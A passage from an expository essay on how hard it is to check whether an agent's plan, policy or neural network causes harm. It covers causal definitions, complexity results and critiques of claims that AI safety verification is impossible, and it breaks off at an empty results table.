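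Someone therefore has to choose the threshold without knowing the best value a plan can reach. In the trolley case, a threshold of 5 would forbid every option, because the best reachable value is 4. If the threshold is too low, it permits plans that are worse than they need to be. For example, if rescuing one person from the burning house is good enough, a robot may leave a second person inside even when it could carry both out with no extra effort. A rule could forbid the robot to do less good when doing more would take no extra effort, but to enforce that rule the verifier would again have to search for a better plan.

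## Does the difficulty depend on how causation and harm are defined?

The do-no-harm principle counts a harm against a plan only if leaving out some of the plan's actions would have prevented it. This test goes wrong in cases that philosophers call preemption, where a backup cause would have produced the same harm. In the standard example, Suzy and Billy each throw a stone at a bottle. Both aim perfectly, but Suzy's stone arrives first and shatters the bottle. If she hadn't thrown, Billy's stone would have shattered it a moment later. The bottle breaks even if her throw is deleted, so the test implies that she didn't break it.

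*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) describes a case with higher stakes. A military drone finds two camps close together, one holding refugees and the other holding rebels who are about to kill all the refugees. The drone can't tell which camp is which, bombs one, and hits the refugees. Do-no-harm permits the bombing because the refugees would have died anyway, yet it seems clear that the drone harmed them. A definition that handles such cases has to allow more comparisons than deletion does, which could make it harder to check.

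### Causal models

A structural causal model describes a situation with variables and equations. Exogenous variables get their values from outside the model, and a list of these values is called a context. The other variables are endogenous, and each has an equation that determines its value. The equations cannot form a loop, so a program can compute every value from the context in one pass. An intervention replaces a variable's equation with a fixed value, and recomputing the rest shows what would have happened if that variable had been different.

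Halpern's model of the bottle has five endogenous variables, each 0 or 1. The context sets ST and BT, for "Suzy throws" and "Billy throws", to 1. The other three have these equations:

- SH = ST: Suzy's stone hits if she throws.
- BH = BT ∧ ¬SH: Billy's stone hits if he throws and Suzy's stone does not hit.
- BS = SH ∨ BH: the bottle shatters if either stone hits.

In a cruder model with only the two throws and the bottle, the children would have identical roles, so no definition applied to it could single out Suzy.

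### Holding facts fixed

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl published a definition of actual cause in 2001 and updated it in 2005. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, then proposed a simpler version. Under the 2015 definition, a set of facts X = x is an actual cause of an effect φ if it meets three conditions:

1. Both X = x and φ actually happened.
2. There are other values x′ for X, and a set W of other variables, such that φ would not have happened if X had been x′ while every variable in W kept its actual value.
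3. No smaller part of X = x meets the first two conditions.

If W is empty, the second condition is ordinary deletion. The table shows what a non-empty W adds.

| Change to the actual situation | SH | BH | BS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Suzy doesn't throw | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Suzy doesn't throw, BH stays 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Billy doesn't throw | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Billy's stone never hit the bottle. If we hold that fact fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle doesn't break, so her throw is a cause. Billy's throw isn't a cause, because Suzy's stone hits whether or not he throws, and holding other facts at their actual values can't change that.

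The third condition removes irrelevant facts from causes. Without it, if dropping a lit cigarette causes a fire, then dropping the cigarette and sneezing also causes the fire. The condition also affects cases like the lamp and the candle that each light a bedroom. Neither by itself is a cause of the light, but the two together are, and Halpern calls each of them part of a cause.

The 2001 and 2005 definitions let W take values that it did not actually have, such as Billy not throwing. To avoid false causes, they also require that φ still happen when X keeps its actual value and W is changed, even if any of the remaining variables are reset to their actual values. In 2005 Halpern and Pearl strengthened this requirement so that φ must also happen when only some of the changes to W are made.

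Whether an action counts as a cause can depend on the definition. Suppose a prisoner will die if B fires a gun that A has loaded for him, or if C loads and fires his own gun. A loads B's gun, but B does not fire it, and C shoots and kills the prisoner. Under the 2001 definition, A's loading the gun is a cause of the death, because it would have mattered if B had shot and C had not. It is not a cause under the 2005 definition, because if only C's action is changed, the prisoner lives even though A loaded the gun. It is not a cause under the 2015 definition either.

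### What each version costs

Under the 2015 definition, one can prove that a single fact is a cause by naming x′ and W, since anyone can then recompute the model and check that φ fails. The problem is therefore in NP. If the proposed cause consists of several facts, one must also prove that no smaller set of them is a cause, which is a coNP question.

Problems that combine the two make up the class DP. A "yes" answer in DP requires a "yes" to one NP question and a "no" to another. For example, the largest group of mutual friends on Facebook has exactly 300 members if there is a group of 300 and no group of 301. A list of names proves the first part, but no similarly short proof of the second is known.

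The earlier definitions lead to a higher class, Σ₂ᴾ. Its questions have the form "is there a choice for which a condition holds in every case?" Here the choice is a setting of W, and the cases are all the ways of undoing parts of it. A proposed choice is no longer a quick witness, because checking every case is itself a coNP problem. D₂ᴾ is built like DP but one level up, so a "yes" requires a "yes" to one Σ₂ᴾ question and a "no" to another.

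*The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality* (Aleksandrowicz, Chockler and colleagues, 2014) introduced the complexity class D₂ᴾ to classify the 2005 definition of causation. Thomas Eiter and Thomas Lukasiewicz had classified the 2001 version in 2002, and Halpern classified his own definition.

| Definition | Cause with one fact | Cause with any number of facts |
|---|---|---|
| 2001, binary models | NP-complete | the same, since causes never need more than one fact |
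| 2001, general models | Σ₂ᴾ-complete | the same |
| 2005 | Σ₂ᴾ-complete | D₂ᴾ-complete |
| 2015 | NP-complete | DP-complete |

The 2001 definition is easier to check in binary models than in general ones because, as Eiter and Lukasiewicz showed, one can skip its challenges in binary models without changing any verdict. The 2005 definition adds challenges that one can't skip, so it is equally hard to check in both. All these classes lie inside PSPACE, so checking a cause under any of the definitions is no harder than checking the utilitarian principle.

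Even a plan with one action can be hard to judge under the 2015 definition, because we can translate 3-SAT into the question of whether the action caused a harm. Take a 3-SAT formula over the variables v₁, …, vₙ, and let the action *press* make x and every vᵢ true. An event then causes a harm if x is true or if the formula is false for the current values of v₁, …, vₙ. In the actual run, x is true, so the harm occurs. Without the press, x is false, and every vᵢ is false unless we hold it at its actual value, true. Each choice of which vᵢ to hold fixed therefore gives one assignment of truth values, and the harm disappears exactly when that assignment satisfies the formula. So the press is a cause of the harm if and only if the formula is satisfiable. Under plain deletion, we would only need to simulate the plan once with the press and once without it.

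### Models without "not"

Preemption depends on a negation, since Billy's stone hits only if Suzy's does *not*. Engineers often use models without negation, such as fault trees, which trace how failures combine using only "and" and "or". Caltais, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga (2026), in *Actual causality in fault trees*, give the example of a lock in Utrecht that opens for migrating fish when someone sees them on an underwater camera. It stays shut if the electricity fails, or if the public and the lock operator both fail to raise the alert.

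In such a model, repairing one failure never creates another, so holding facts fixed can't reveal a hidden cause. One can also check that a cause is minimal by leaving out one fact at a time. The 2015 definition therefore takes only polynomial time to check on fault trees, while the 2001 and 2005 definitions are still NP-complete. (The list of contributions in the paper's introduction swaps the 2005 and 2015 versions.)

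A similar restriction makes do-no-harm easy to check. If leaving out actions can never bring about a given harm, then doing nothing is the subplan most likely to avoid it, so the check only needs to compare the plan with doing nothing.

### A default and a contrast

Causing a bad outcome is not always the same as harming someone. Beckers and colleagues add two things to the 2015 definition of cause. They give each outcome a utility u, and they choose a default utility d, below which an outcome can count as harm. An event X = x then harms a person if it meets two conditions:

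1. The actual outcome o is worth less than the default, so u(o) < d.
2. There are an alternative x′ and a better outcome o′ such that X being x *rather than* x′ caused o *rather than* o′.

In one of their examples, a self-driving car with Bob as its driver is 8 seconds from hitting a stationary car on a highway. Bob would need 10 seconds to take control. The self-driving car steers into the safety fence, which injures him much less severely than doing nothing would have. If the model includes only these two alternatives, no better outcome was available, and the car did not harm Bob. Bob claims that he could have swerved around the obstacle if the car had alerted him. If the model includes that possibility, and the default is better than his actual injury, the car harmed him.

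The definition leaves the default open, which Beckers and colleagues regard as an advantage. People who disagree about whether a doctor harms a patient in great pain by performing euthanasia can be understood as disagreeing about the default. So can a family and a hospital arguing over a tumour that an AI system missed. The hospital may say that using the system was the best policy, so what happened should be compared with the outcomes possible under that policy.

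A companion paper, *Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022), measures how much harm an event did. The amount is the largest value of min(d, u(o′)) − u(o) across the alternatives, or 0 if that value is negative or there are no alternatives. If Bob's utility is 4 after his injury and would have been 10 had he escaped unhurt, and the default is 8, the car did him 8 − 4 = 4 units of harm.

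How much harm an action is judged to cause depends on the definition used, as a medical example from Richens, Beard and Thompson shows. A disease kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% and does nothing for the rest, while Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%, so 80% survive under either treatment. Richens, Beard and Thompson compare each treatment only with no treatment. On their account, Treatment 1 harms nobody and Treatment 2 harms 10%, because half of those it kills would have died anyway. Beckers and colleagues compare all three options and count a death caused by treatment as harm even if the disease would have killed the patient. They find that Treatment 2 harms all 20% and that Treatment 1 harms 16%, presumably the patients who die under it but whom Treatment 2 would have cured. The 16% figure is harder to accept, since doctors don't usually think of a treatment that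 failed to work as harming the patient.

### The cost of deciding and measuring harm

In an appendix to *Quantifying Harm*, Beckers and colleagues prove that deciding whether an event harmed someone is DP-complete, as is deciding whether it was a cause. The problem is in DP because checking the utilities adds only a few comparisons of numbers. It is DP-hard because any question about whether an event causes φ can be turned into a question about harm by adding an outcome variable, worth 0 if φ happens and 1 if it doesn't, and setting the default to 1. The event then harms someone exactly when it causes φ.

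Computing the amount of harm is complete for the class FP^NP[log n]. "FP" means that the answer is a value, such as a number, and not just yes or no. "NP[log n]" means that a polynomial-time program can find the value by using an imaginary device that solves any NP problem in one step, and that the number of uses may grow only with the logarithm of the input's length. Beckers and colleagues' program lists the possible amounts of harm in order and uses the device to check whether the true amount is at least the middle one. Each check halves the list, so 1,000 possible amounts take about ten rounds.

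The hardness proof starts from the problem of finding the largest number of variables that can be true in a satisfying assignment of a formula. It builds a model in which the amount of harm is always one more than that number. The construction as printed has a gap. It treats all the formula's variables together as the cause, which usually violates the third condition because changing fewer of them would be enough. It also requires that a variable be 1 even though the model fixes it at 0.

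The *press* example repairs the proof. The outcome is worth −1 if the agent presses the button or the formula is false, and otherwise it is worth the number of true vᵢ. The default is set to n + 1. If the formula is satisfiable, the harm done by the press is one more than the largest number of vᵢ that are true in any satisfying assignment. If the formula is unsatisfiable, the harm is 0. The cause is a single fact, so the third condition holds automatically.

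### Does this matter in practice?

Beckers and colleagues do not expect complexity to be a major obstacle. They argue that many models of interest are small enough for exhaustive search, and that large ones, such as models of public policy, probably have symmetries that simplify the work. They add that plain deletion often suffices, and that it takes time polynomial in the number of combinations of values the candidate cause can take.

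This last point doesn't help much with plans, because a plan with n actions has 2ⁿ combinations of actions to keep or omit. *Efficiently Checking Actual Causality with SAT Solving* (Ibrahim, Rehwald and Pretschner, 2019) reports that exhaustive search often gave no answer within five minutes on models with more than 30 variables.

Their own method better supports the optimistic view. It translates the question into a formula and passes it to a SAT solver, a program that searches for an assignment of values that makes the formula true. The formula states that the effect doesn't happen and that the candidate cause has the opposite of its actual value. Every other variable must either satisfy its equation or keep its actual value. Because the formula allows both options for each of these variables, it covers every possible W, and the solver doesn't have to list them. For the bottle, the solver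 finds an assignment in which Suzy doesn't throw, Billy throws but doesn't hit, and the bottle survives.

The solver took about a millisecond each on a 36-variable model of an insider stealing a security key and a 41-variable model of a leak in an undersea oil and gas system. On models of about 4,000 variables, it took less than 8 seconds, or less than 4 with an improved version of the method. *From Checking to Inference* (Ibrahim and Pretschner, 2020) used an optimisation program to find a cause instead of checking a proposed one. Finding a cause took 8 seconds with 4,000 variables and 63 seconds with 8,000.

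Applying these methods to a plan would mean giving each fact a separate variable for every step. A task with 40 facts and a plan of 100 steps would then need about 4,000 variables, which is within the range of these experiments. But the largest models were artificial and consisted mostly of binary trees, where each variable affects the result along only one path. In a plan whose steps repeatedly undo and restore one another's effects, a variable can affect the result along several paths, so these timings are little guide to how long checking such a plan would take.

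Listing every cause is much harder than finding one. *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (Woydt, Kersting and colleagues, 2026) presents the first method proven to find all the causes of an event under the 2015 definition and no false ones. The method starts from the result that didn't happen, such as an intact bottle, and works backwards through the equations to find every combination of values that would have produced it. It then goes through the sets of variables that could have influenced the result. With *a* such variables, it makes about 3ᵃ checks in the worst case, because each variable can be part of the cause, held fixed, or left alone.

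The program handled all 390 random test models, which had up to 15 variables, but ran out of memory with 16 variables on a machine with 32 GB. Each additional yes-or-no variable doubles the number of combinations to store, so doubling the memory would allow only about one more variable. Methods that look for a single cause were faster on the same models. An overseer needs only one cause to block a harmful plan, but someone dividing the blame afterwards may need to know all the causes.

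### Changing the test for plans

Suppose a verifier uses a version of do-no-harm that can hold facts fixed, and so forbids the drone's bombing. A witness against a plan then consists of a harmful fact, the actions to leave out, and the facts to hold at their actual values. This is still short and quick to check, so the new test is coNP-complete, like the old one. Only short plans become much harder to judge, as the *press* example shows. For long plans, the change affects the verdicts but not the complexity class. The new version also counts throwing a man off the overloaded boat as a cause of his death, which HERA does not. The boat did not in fact sink, and if we hold that fixed, he would have lived had the crew not thrown him into the sea.

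The verifier can skip the third condition, because any set of actions that meets the second contains a smallest subset that also meets it. The third condition is needed only to identify exactly which actions caused the harm, and checking it raises the complexity from NP to DP. Requiring a cause to survive every partial change, as the 2005 definition does, raises the complexity by one level of the polynomial hierarchy. Default utilities add almost no complexity, although they can reverse a verdict. Comparing the plan with alternatives that use other actions, instead of ones that only leave actions out, raises the complexity to PSPACE only if the alternatives can be exponentially longer than the plan.

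Halpern writes that he knows no convincing way to argue that any definition of cause is the right one, and that one can only show a definition is useful. By that standard, needing less computation is a legitimate reason to prefer the 2015 version, but a weak one if that version gives wrong answers about the plans that matter.

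## What changes when outcomes are uncertain, others act, or the agent itself must be certified?

The results so far assume that the verifier knows the starting state, that every action has exactly one outcome, and that only the agent makes choices. Few real tasks meet these assumptions. Without them, most tests become harder, and instead of a fixed plan, the verifier may have to examine a policy or the program that produces the plans.

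### Unknown starting states

Suppose a robot has a fixed plan but doesn't know whether a door is locked, whether a patient has eaten, or the values of 28 other yes-or-no variables. The plan has more than a billion possible starting states, and a cautious verifier will require it to be permissible from all of them. Under that requirement, even checking that the plan never ends with a harmful fact is coNP-complete. The problem is in coNP because a single bad starting state is a short proof that the plan fails. To show hardness, let the unknown variables be those of a 3-SAT formula, and let the plan evaluate the clauses and then cause a harm if all of them are true. The plan is harmless from every starting state exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable.

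Do-no-harm stays coNP-complete, because a witness only needs to include a starting state along with the actions to leave out. The utilitarian test stays in PSPACE, but its verdicts become hard to accept. In a case that the philosopher Derek Parfit took from Donald Regan, ten miners are in one of two shafts, nobody knows which, and the water is rising. Blocking the right shaft saves all ten, blocking the wrong one drowns all ten, and if neither is blocked, one miner dies. Most people would block neither. The test rejects that choice from both starting states, because in each of them blocking the right shaft would have saved everyone.

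A more reasonable test would reject a plan only if some alternative does better from every possible starting state. Blocking neither shaft passes this test. But applying the test requires planning without observation, which means finding one sequence of actions that works from every starting state. Patrik Haslum and Peter Jonsson proved in 1999 that this problem is EXPSPACE-complete, so it is among the hardest problems solvable with exponential memory. A planner that cannot observe the world has to track every state it might be in, which takes 2ᵏ bits for k yes-or-no variables. The utilitarian proof carries over if the agent may take action a₂ only when the original task's goal certainly holds.

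The new test is also too lenient. It permits blocking a shaft at random, because no alternative saves more miners in both cases. The verifier needs probabilities to rule that out.

### Chance

If the miners are equally likely to be in either shaft, blocking one saves five of them on average, and blocking neither saves nine. A verifier can compare averages like these for any fixed plan, but the number of outcomes it must add up doubles with each action that can succeed or fail. Michael Littman, Judy Goldsmith and Martin Mundhenk proved in 1998 that it is PP-complete to decide whether a fixed plan succeeds with at least a given probability.

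PP is the class of questions about whether more than half of all possible cases have some property that is quick to check in each case. Suppose a plan tosses a fair coin to set each variable of a 3-SAT formula, evaluates the clauses, and causes a harm if all of them are true. The chance of harm is the share of assignments that satisfy the formula. Six of the eight assignments satisfy the two-clause formula in the do-no-harm example, so the chance there is 75%. Deciding whether the chance exceeds some limit requires counting the satisfying assignments, which can't be done by examining a single outcome.

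PP contains both NP and coNP and lies inside PSPACE. Checking whether the final value meets a threshold is one of the quickest tests when outcomes are predictable, but when they depend on chance it is at least as hard as checking do-no-harm. A strict rule can be easier to check exactly than a lenient one. Checking "the plan never causes this harm" is in coNP, because one bad outcome refutes it, while checking "the plan causes this harm at most once in a thousand runs" is PP-complete.

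### Policies that react to what happens

An agent that can observe the results of its actions usually does better with a policy than with a fixed plan. In *The Planning Spectrum*, Pistore and Vardi (2011) compare three standards for a policy when actions have several possible outcomes. A strong policy reaches its goal whatever happens, and a weak one reaches it in at least one possible run. A strong cyclic policy can still reach its goal from any point in a run. "Try to pick up the cup until it works" is strong cyclic, because it fails only if the cup slips every time.

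The weak standard is useless for a rule against harm, because nearly every policy has some lucky run in which nobody gets hurt. Such a rule needs the strong standard, while strong cyclic may be enough for a duty such as bringing a patient water. Pistore and Vardi treat the outcomes as moves in a game, where a hostile player and a friendly player take turns choosing what happens. They show that the infinitely many ways to arrange the turns produce only eight different standards, and only three if the goal is just to reach a certain kind of state.

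Finding a strong policy for a goal written in linear temporal logic is 2EXPTIME-complete. Problems in this class can take doubly exponential time, which grows like 2 to the power 2ⁿ. Jussi Rintanen showed in 2004 that finding a strong policy for an ordinary goal is also 2EXPTIME-complete if actions have several outcomes and the agent sees only some of the variables. The problem is EXP-complete if the agent sees all of them.

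Judging a given policy against a rule such as "never end with a harmful fact" is easier. If the policy computes each action quickly and stops after a number of steps no larger than the input size, a run that breaks the rule is a short witness of the violation, and the check is coNP-complete. Without that limit on steps, the shortest such run can be exponentially long, and the check is PSPACE-complete. But if a principle compares the policy with everything else the agent could have done, checking it again requires searching for a better alternative, so judging a policy includes the work of finding one.

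### Numbers without a limit

Planning with numeric variables can be undecidable: no algorithm, however long it runs, can correctly determine for every task whether a plan exists. In 2002, Malte Helmert worked out which kinds of numeric conditions and effects make planning undecidable. Two counters are enough if actions can add 1, subtract 1, and test whether a counter is at 0. Marvin Minsky had shown that a machine with these abilities can simulate any computer program. One can therefore build a planning task whose goal is reachable exactly when a given program halts, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it halts.

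With such counters, checking a fixed plan against do-no-harm is still coNP-complete, because every subplan is short and easy to simulate, but the utilitarian and Asimovian tests become undecidable. A verifier could try longer and longer alternatives and reject the plan as soon as it found a better one, but if no better plan existed, the search would never end. Limiting the size of each number makes the tests decidable again in principle. A counter that stops at a billion fits into 30 bits, so the tests are back in PSPACE.

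### Responsibility among several agents

Other agents are a source of uncertainty too, and they raise the question of who is responsible for what happens. Parker and colleagues consider the fixed plan of one agent and treat every combination of plans by the others as possible. Besides passive responsibility for an outcome that the agent could have prevented, they define two other kinds:

- An agent is actively responsible if its plan guarantees the outcome whatever the others do, and the outcome was not inevitable.
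- An agent is contributively responsible if it belongs to a group whose actions together guarantee the outcome, and the actions of the rest of the group would not.

Parker and colleagues give an example in which three men push a car off a cliff, although two would have been enough. No man is actively responsible, because he could not have done it alone, and none is passively responsible, because the other two could have pushed the car off without him. Each is contributively responsible, because he and one of the others form a group that needs both members. Parker and colleagues prove that whenever an avoidable outcome occurs, at least one agent is contributively responsible for it.

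A verifier can assess an agent's responsibility after the event, when everyone's actions are known, or in advance, by checking whether the plan would make the agent responsible in at least one possible future.

| Responsibility | After the event | In advance |
|---|---|---|
| Passive | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Active | polynomial time with the answers to two NP questions | polynomial time with the answers to polynomially many NP questions |
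| Contributive | in Σ₂ᴾ | NP-complete |

For active responsibility, and for contributive responsibility after the event, these are only upper limits. All of them lie inside PSPACE, because the plans have a fixed length. Contributive responsibility is easier to anticipate than to attribute because a plan could lead to it exactly when it could lead to passive responsibility. Before the car goes over, each man has to reckon with a future in which one of the others stops pushing, and in that future he could save the car by stopping too. (The printed proof that passive responsibility is NP-hard asks about an outcome that does not occur in the plan it constructs. Asking about the opposite outcome, and evaluating the formula in the last state, repairs it.)

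Parker and colleagues also prove that agents can achieve a shared goal without communicating. If each agent picks a plan that could never make it passively responsible for the goal's failure, the goal is achieved whenever it is achievable. But an agent may have no such plan. Suppose two cars have two steps in which to cross a junction, and the shared goal is that the first car gets across without a collision. Every plan could make the first car passively responsible for failure, because it may hit the other car if it moves at either step, and if it never moves, it fails to cross when it could have.

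An agent always has a plan that avoids active responsibility for a given outcome, and Parker and colleagues suggest that verifying that its plan does so could be a step towards provably safe agents. It would be a small step, since a car that drives straight into the junction is not actively responsible for the collision if the other driver could have waited.

### When does an agent have an excuse?

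*Computational Grounding of Responsibility Attribution and Anticipation in LTLf* (De Giacomo, Lorini and colleagues, 2024) applies these ideas to policies. In its example, a robot decides twice a day whether to water a plant, and it may also rain. Suppose the plant should get water exactly once, but the robot waters it in the morning and it rains in the evening. The robot is passively responsible for the failure, because in that weather it would have succeeded by never watering the plant. But it has an excuse, because it could not have known that it would rain.

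De Giacomo and colleagues call passive responsibility inexcusable if the agent had another policy that would have done at least as well in every possible environment and better in the actual one. Some policy always avoids inexcusable responsibility, and they consider this the most useful of the notions they study. It works well for the plant but not for the miners. If the rescuers block neither shaft, someone is certain to die, while blocking one of them might save everyone. Blocking neither is therefore inexcusable if the outcome to avoid is "someone dies", because the definition then treats one death and ten as the same failure.

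The complexity depends on which part of the input grows while the others stay fixed.

| Responsibility of a policy | Outcome formula | Description of the environment | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | PSPACE-complete | 2EXPTIME-complete | polynomial |
| Passive | PSPACE-complete | 2EXPTIME-complete | polynomial |
| Inexcusable passive | 2EXPTIME-complete | 2EXPTIME-complete | polynomial |

Handling the environment takes a lot of computation because its description is also a formula. The verifier has to turn this formula into a machine that tracks everything the environment may still do, and the machine can have doubly exponentially many states. If the verifier is given the machine instead of the formula, the remaining work takes time polynomial in the machine's size.

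Excuses take a lot of computation to check because whether an agent did its best depends on what it could have achieved. An agent that gives up at once has no excuse if some other policy would have guaranteed success. De Giacomo and colleagues' hardness proof uses this to reduce finding a successful policy to checking an excuse, much as the utilitarian proof reduces planning to checking whether a better outcome was possible.

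The favorable results in the last column of the table assume that the policy is a machine with every state listed. For a neural network, that list would be far too long to write down.

### Certifying the agent once

Checking every plan separately means repeating the work each time. A verifier might prefer to certify the agent itself, by showing that anything it does is acceptable. This means checking that a policy in compact form, such as a neural network or a program, satisfies the constraints on every input.

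| Object | Possible inputs | Checking a simple property |
|---|---|---|
| Policy that computes a logical formula | m bits | coNP-complete |
| Feed-forward neural network | a fixed number of values | coNP-complete |
| Transformer with unique hard attention | texts of any length | EXPSPACE-complete |
| Any program | anything | undecidable |

The first result comes from *The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025), which argues on five separate grounds that machine learning cannot produce provably safe AI. The proof uses a policy that acts safely on an input exactly when a given formula is true for that input. The policy is safe on all inputs exactly when the formula is always true, and checking whether a formula is always true is coNP-complete. Yao assumes only that the system can compute any yes-or-no function on m different inputs, while the proof needs a formula with m variables and thus 2ᵐ inputs.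 This gap is easy to repair, because a neural network of roughly the formula's size can compute the formula.

Yao extends the theorem to verifiers that tolerate some failures, but only if the tolerated share of m-bit inputs is below 2⁻ᵐ, which allows no failures at all. He also holds that society will demand failure rates of one in a billion or lower from powerful systems. This is plausible, since a system making a thousand decisions a second would still fail about 31 times a year at that rate. But for inputs of 30 bits or more, one in a billion is above 2⁻ᵐ, so the proof doesn't apply. For shorter inputs, a computer can test every input, since there are at most 537 million. Deciding exactly whether a policy with long inputs fails less than once in a billion inputs is still hard, because it is a counting problem like those in PP. But about three billion random tests would give a 95% chance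 of catching a policy that fails more often than that.

Yao anticipates the objection that worst-case results may have little bearing on typical systems. He replies that a capable AI will seek out edge cases, so every deployment becomes a worst case. But the edge cases an agent seeks out are inputs to its policy, whereas the theorem's worst case is a policy that is hard to verify. An agent that looks for loopholes makes it more important to cover every input, but that doesn't make its policy hard to verify.

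According to Großmann's *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026), Guy Katz and colleagues showed in 2017 that deciding whether a feed-forward network has an input with a given property is NP-complete. Certifying that no bad input exists is therefore coNP-complete.

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, are harder to verify because they accept inputs of varying length. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (2025) proves that deciding whether two transformers give the same answer on every input is EXPSPACE-complete when they use unique hard attention, where each attention head attends only to the position with the highest score. Such transformers can be doubly exponentially smaller than an equivalent machine whose states are listed individually, so even a small one can behave in ways that are extremely hard to analyse. Real transformers spread their attention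 over many positions, but *Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages* (2023) defends the simplification on the ground that trained transformers often focus on very few. Trained transformers also fail in practice to learn parity (whether a number of symbols is odd or even), which hard-attention transformers cannot compute.

The assumption that inputs can be arbitrarily long matters more. Real systems have a maximum input length, and if that limit counts towards the size of the problem, a bad input is a short proof that the system fails, so verification is in coNP. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* also reports a 2026 proof that verification is undecidable for transformers with more realistic attention, but the proof requires numbers of unlimited precision. As with Helmert's counters, fixing the number of digits removes the undecidability if input length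 is limited too. Neither limit makes verification practical, and the same paper describes transformers as still largely beyond the tools that work on feed-forward networks.

According to Großmann, Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues showed in 2021 that, for programs in general, it is undecidable whether an action will cause harm. The difficulty is again the halting problem. A program that runs a computation and then does something harmful will cause harm if and only if the computation halts, so a perfect harm detector would also decide which computations halt.

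### Is AI safety unverifiable in principle?

Two papers from 2026 argue that limits like these rule out safety verification as such. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) uses the Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a piece of data x, which is the length of the shortest program that prints x. In the paper, x records one input to an AI system, the system's output and the policy the system must follow, and P(x) means that the output complies with the policy. Hasan proves that every fixed proof system that proves only true statements has a limit on n above which it cannot prove any statement of the form "P(x) and K(x) > n".

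The proof is correct and adapts an older one by Gregory Chaitin. If the system could prove such a statement for a very large n, a short program could search through all proofs, find that statement and print x. Then x would have a short description, and the statement would be false.

Hasan concludes that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant cases of high complexity. This doesn't follow, because a verifier has to prove only that a case complies, P(x), and can ignore its complexity, K(x). Suppose a robot's log must end with a stop command. Logs can be arbitrarily complex, and a fixed share of them comply, which satisfies Hasan's assumption that compliant cases are plentiful. A verifier can still certify every compliant log by reading its last entry, even though it cannot prove that the log is complex. The conclusion would also undermine Hasan's recommendation to attach a proof of compliance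 to each output, which can't be done if no proof of P(x) exists.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) relies on classical theorems, including Rice's and Trakhtenbrot's. Rice's theorem (1953) generalises the halting problem. It establishes that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether what the program computes has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Trakhtenbrot's theorem (1950) implies that no algorithm can decide, for every logical statement, whether it is true in all finite worlds. Gumbau Mezquita uses Trakhtenbrot's theorem to argue against the proposal to make AI verifiable by restricting it to finite machines that always halt.

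He accepts that exhaustive search can settle, at least in principle, whether any one finite system is safe. But he shows that no algorithm can settle every safety claim about finite systems of every size. Many individual claims of this sort still have proofs. For example, programmers can prove by induction that a sorting program works on lists of any length, although no algorithm could decide every question of that kind.

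The more original part of Gumbau Mezquita's paper concerns systems that rewrite themselves. He proves that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether a rewriting step will preserve its safety status. One of his assumptions is that the rewriting rule turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one. A system that accepts a new version only with a proof that it is safe never does this, so the theorem doesn't cover it. If such a system starts out safe and its proof checker is sound, it stays safe. Its check is incomplete, however, because the system will reject some safe changes that it cannot prove safe. The system also cannot freely replace its proof system with a stronger one, since by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem a sufficiently strong consistent proof system cannot prove even its own consistency.

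Gumbau Mezquita concludes from the theorem that lasting safety can be certified only for a system that has stopped changing what it computes, and that such a system is narrow, not general. Both claims are doubtful. A robot that switches to a verified day program every morning and a verified night program every evening never stops changing, yet a proof about the two programs and the switch between them covers its whole future. A program that learns can be a single fixed function that maps everything it has experienced to its next action. Such a program has stopped changing by his definition, but it need not be narrow.

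He also argues that practical verifiers fail because they can inspect only a finite part of a system's behaviour. This is true of testing, but a verifier can also read the program. If a robot's motor controller caps every speed command at one metre per second, reading its code shows that the cap applies to all commands, including untested ones.

### Systems built to be checkable

The theorems about networks and programs rule out a verifier that is quick and correct for every system. A particular system might still be verifiable, especially if it was designed to be. Großmann argues that alignment is unsolvable in general but agrees that the worst-case results do not make every restricted system hard to check. Yao lists systems that are safe by construction among the remaining options.

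Software engineers already work this way. A compiler's type checker cannot recognise every program that is free of a certain kind of error, so it accepts only programs whose freedom from that error is easy to check, and programmers learn to write such programs. If a language allows only loops with a limit fixed in advance, every program in it halts, and the halting problem doesn't arise.

The speed cap shows how this can work for an agent that contains an unverifiable network. The network proposes a speed, the controller reduces it if necessary, and the proof has to cover only the controller. But a small controller can enforce only rules that it can check quickly from what it observes. It can enforce a speed limit or a list of forbidden commands, but not "cause no avoidable harm", because whether harm was avoidable depends on what would have happened otherwise.

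An agent could instead contain a program that runs the full do-no-harm test and blocks every plan that fails or takes too long to check. Someone would have to certify that program only once, no matter which network proposed the plans. The agent would then do nothing impermissible by the standards of its model, but checking each new plan would still mean solving an instance of a coNP-complete problem, and the program would block some harmless plans.

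## What do approximate checks gain, and what do they miss?

In 2018 Benninger timed the do-no-harm test on whole plans in a modified version of Sokoban, a puzzle game. The player pushes crates around a grid until they cover the goal squares. Benninger added a cat and a train. The harmful facts are the cat's death, which happens if the player or a crate moves onto its square, and a train crash, which happens if a crate is on the track when the train crosses the grid at a set time.

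There were four problems. In the first, the player has to push a crate onto the track and can prevent the crash by pushing it one square further. The second adds a cat and a crash that no plan can prevent. In the third, the direct route runs over the cat, and the harmless route is much longer. The fourth adds an unavoidable crash at step 1 to the third.

An ordinary planner and five moral variants each had an hour per problem. Three variants test every partial plan they consider and steer away from avoidable harm. The first counts all the avoidable harms, the second stops counting at one, and the third stores the states that subplans reach. The other two variants run the full test only on plans that reach the goal. Until then, the fourth steers by the number of harmful facts, whoever caused them, and the fifth doesn't take harm into account. Each planner ran once with an estimate of the distance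 to the goal and once without, so the table gives ranges.

| Planner (times in seconds) | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | Problem 3 | Problem 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
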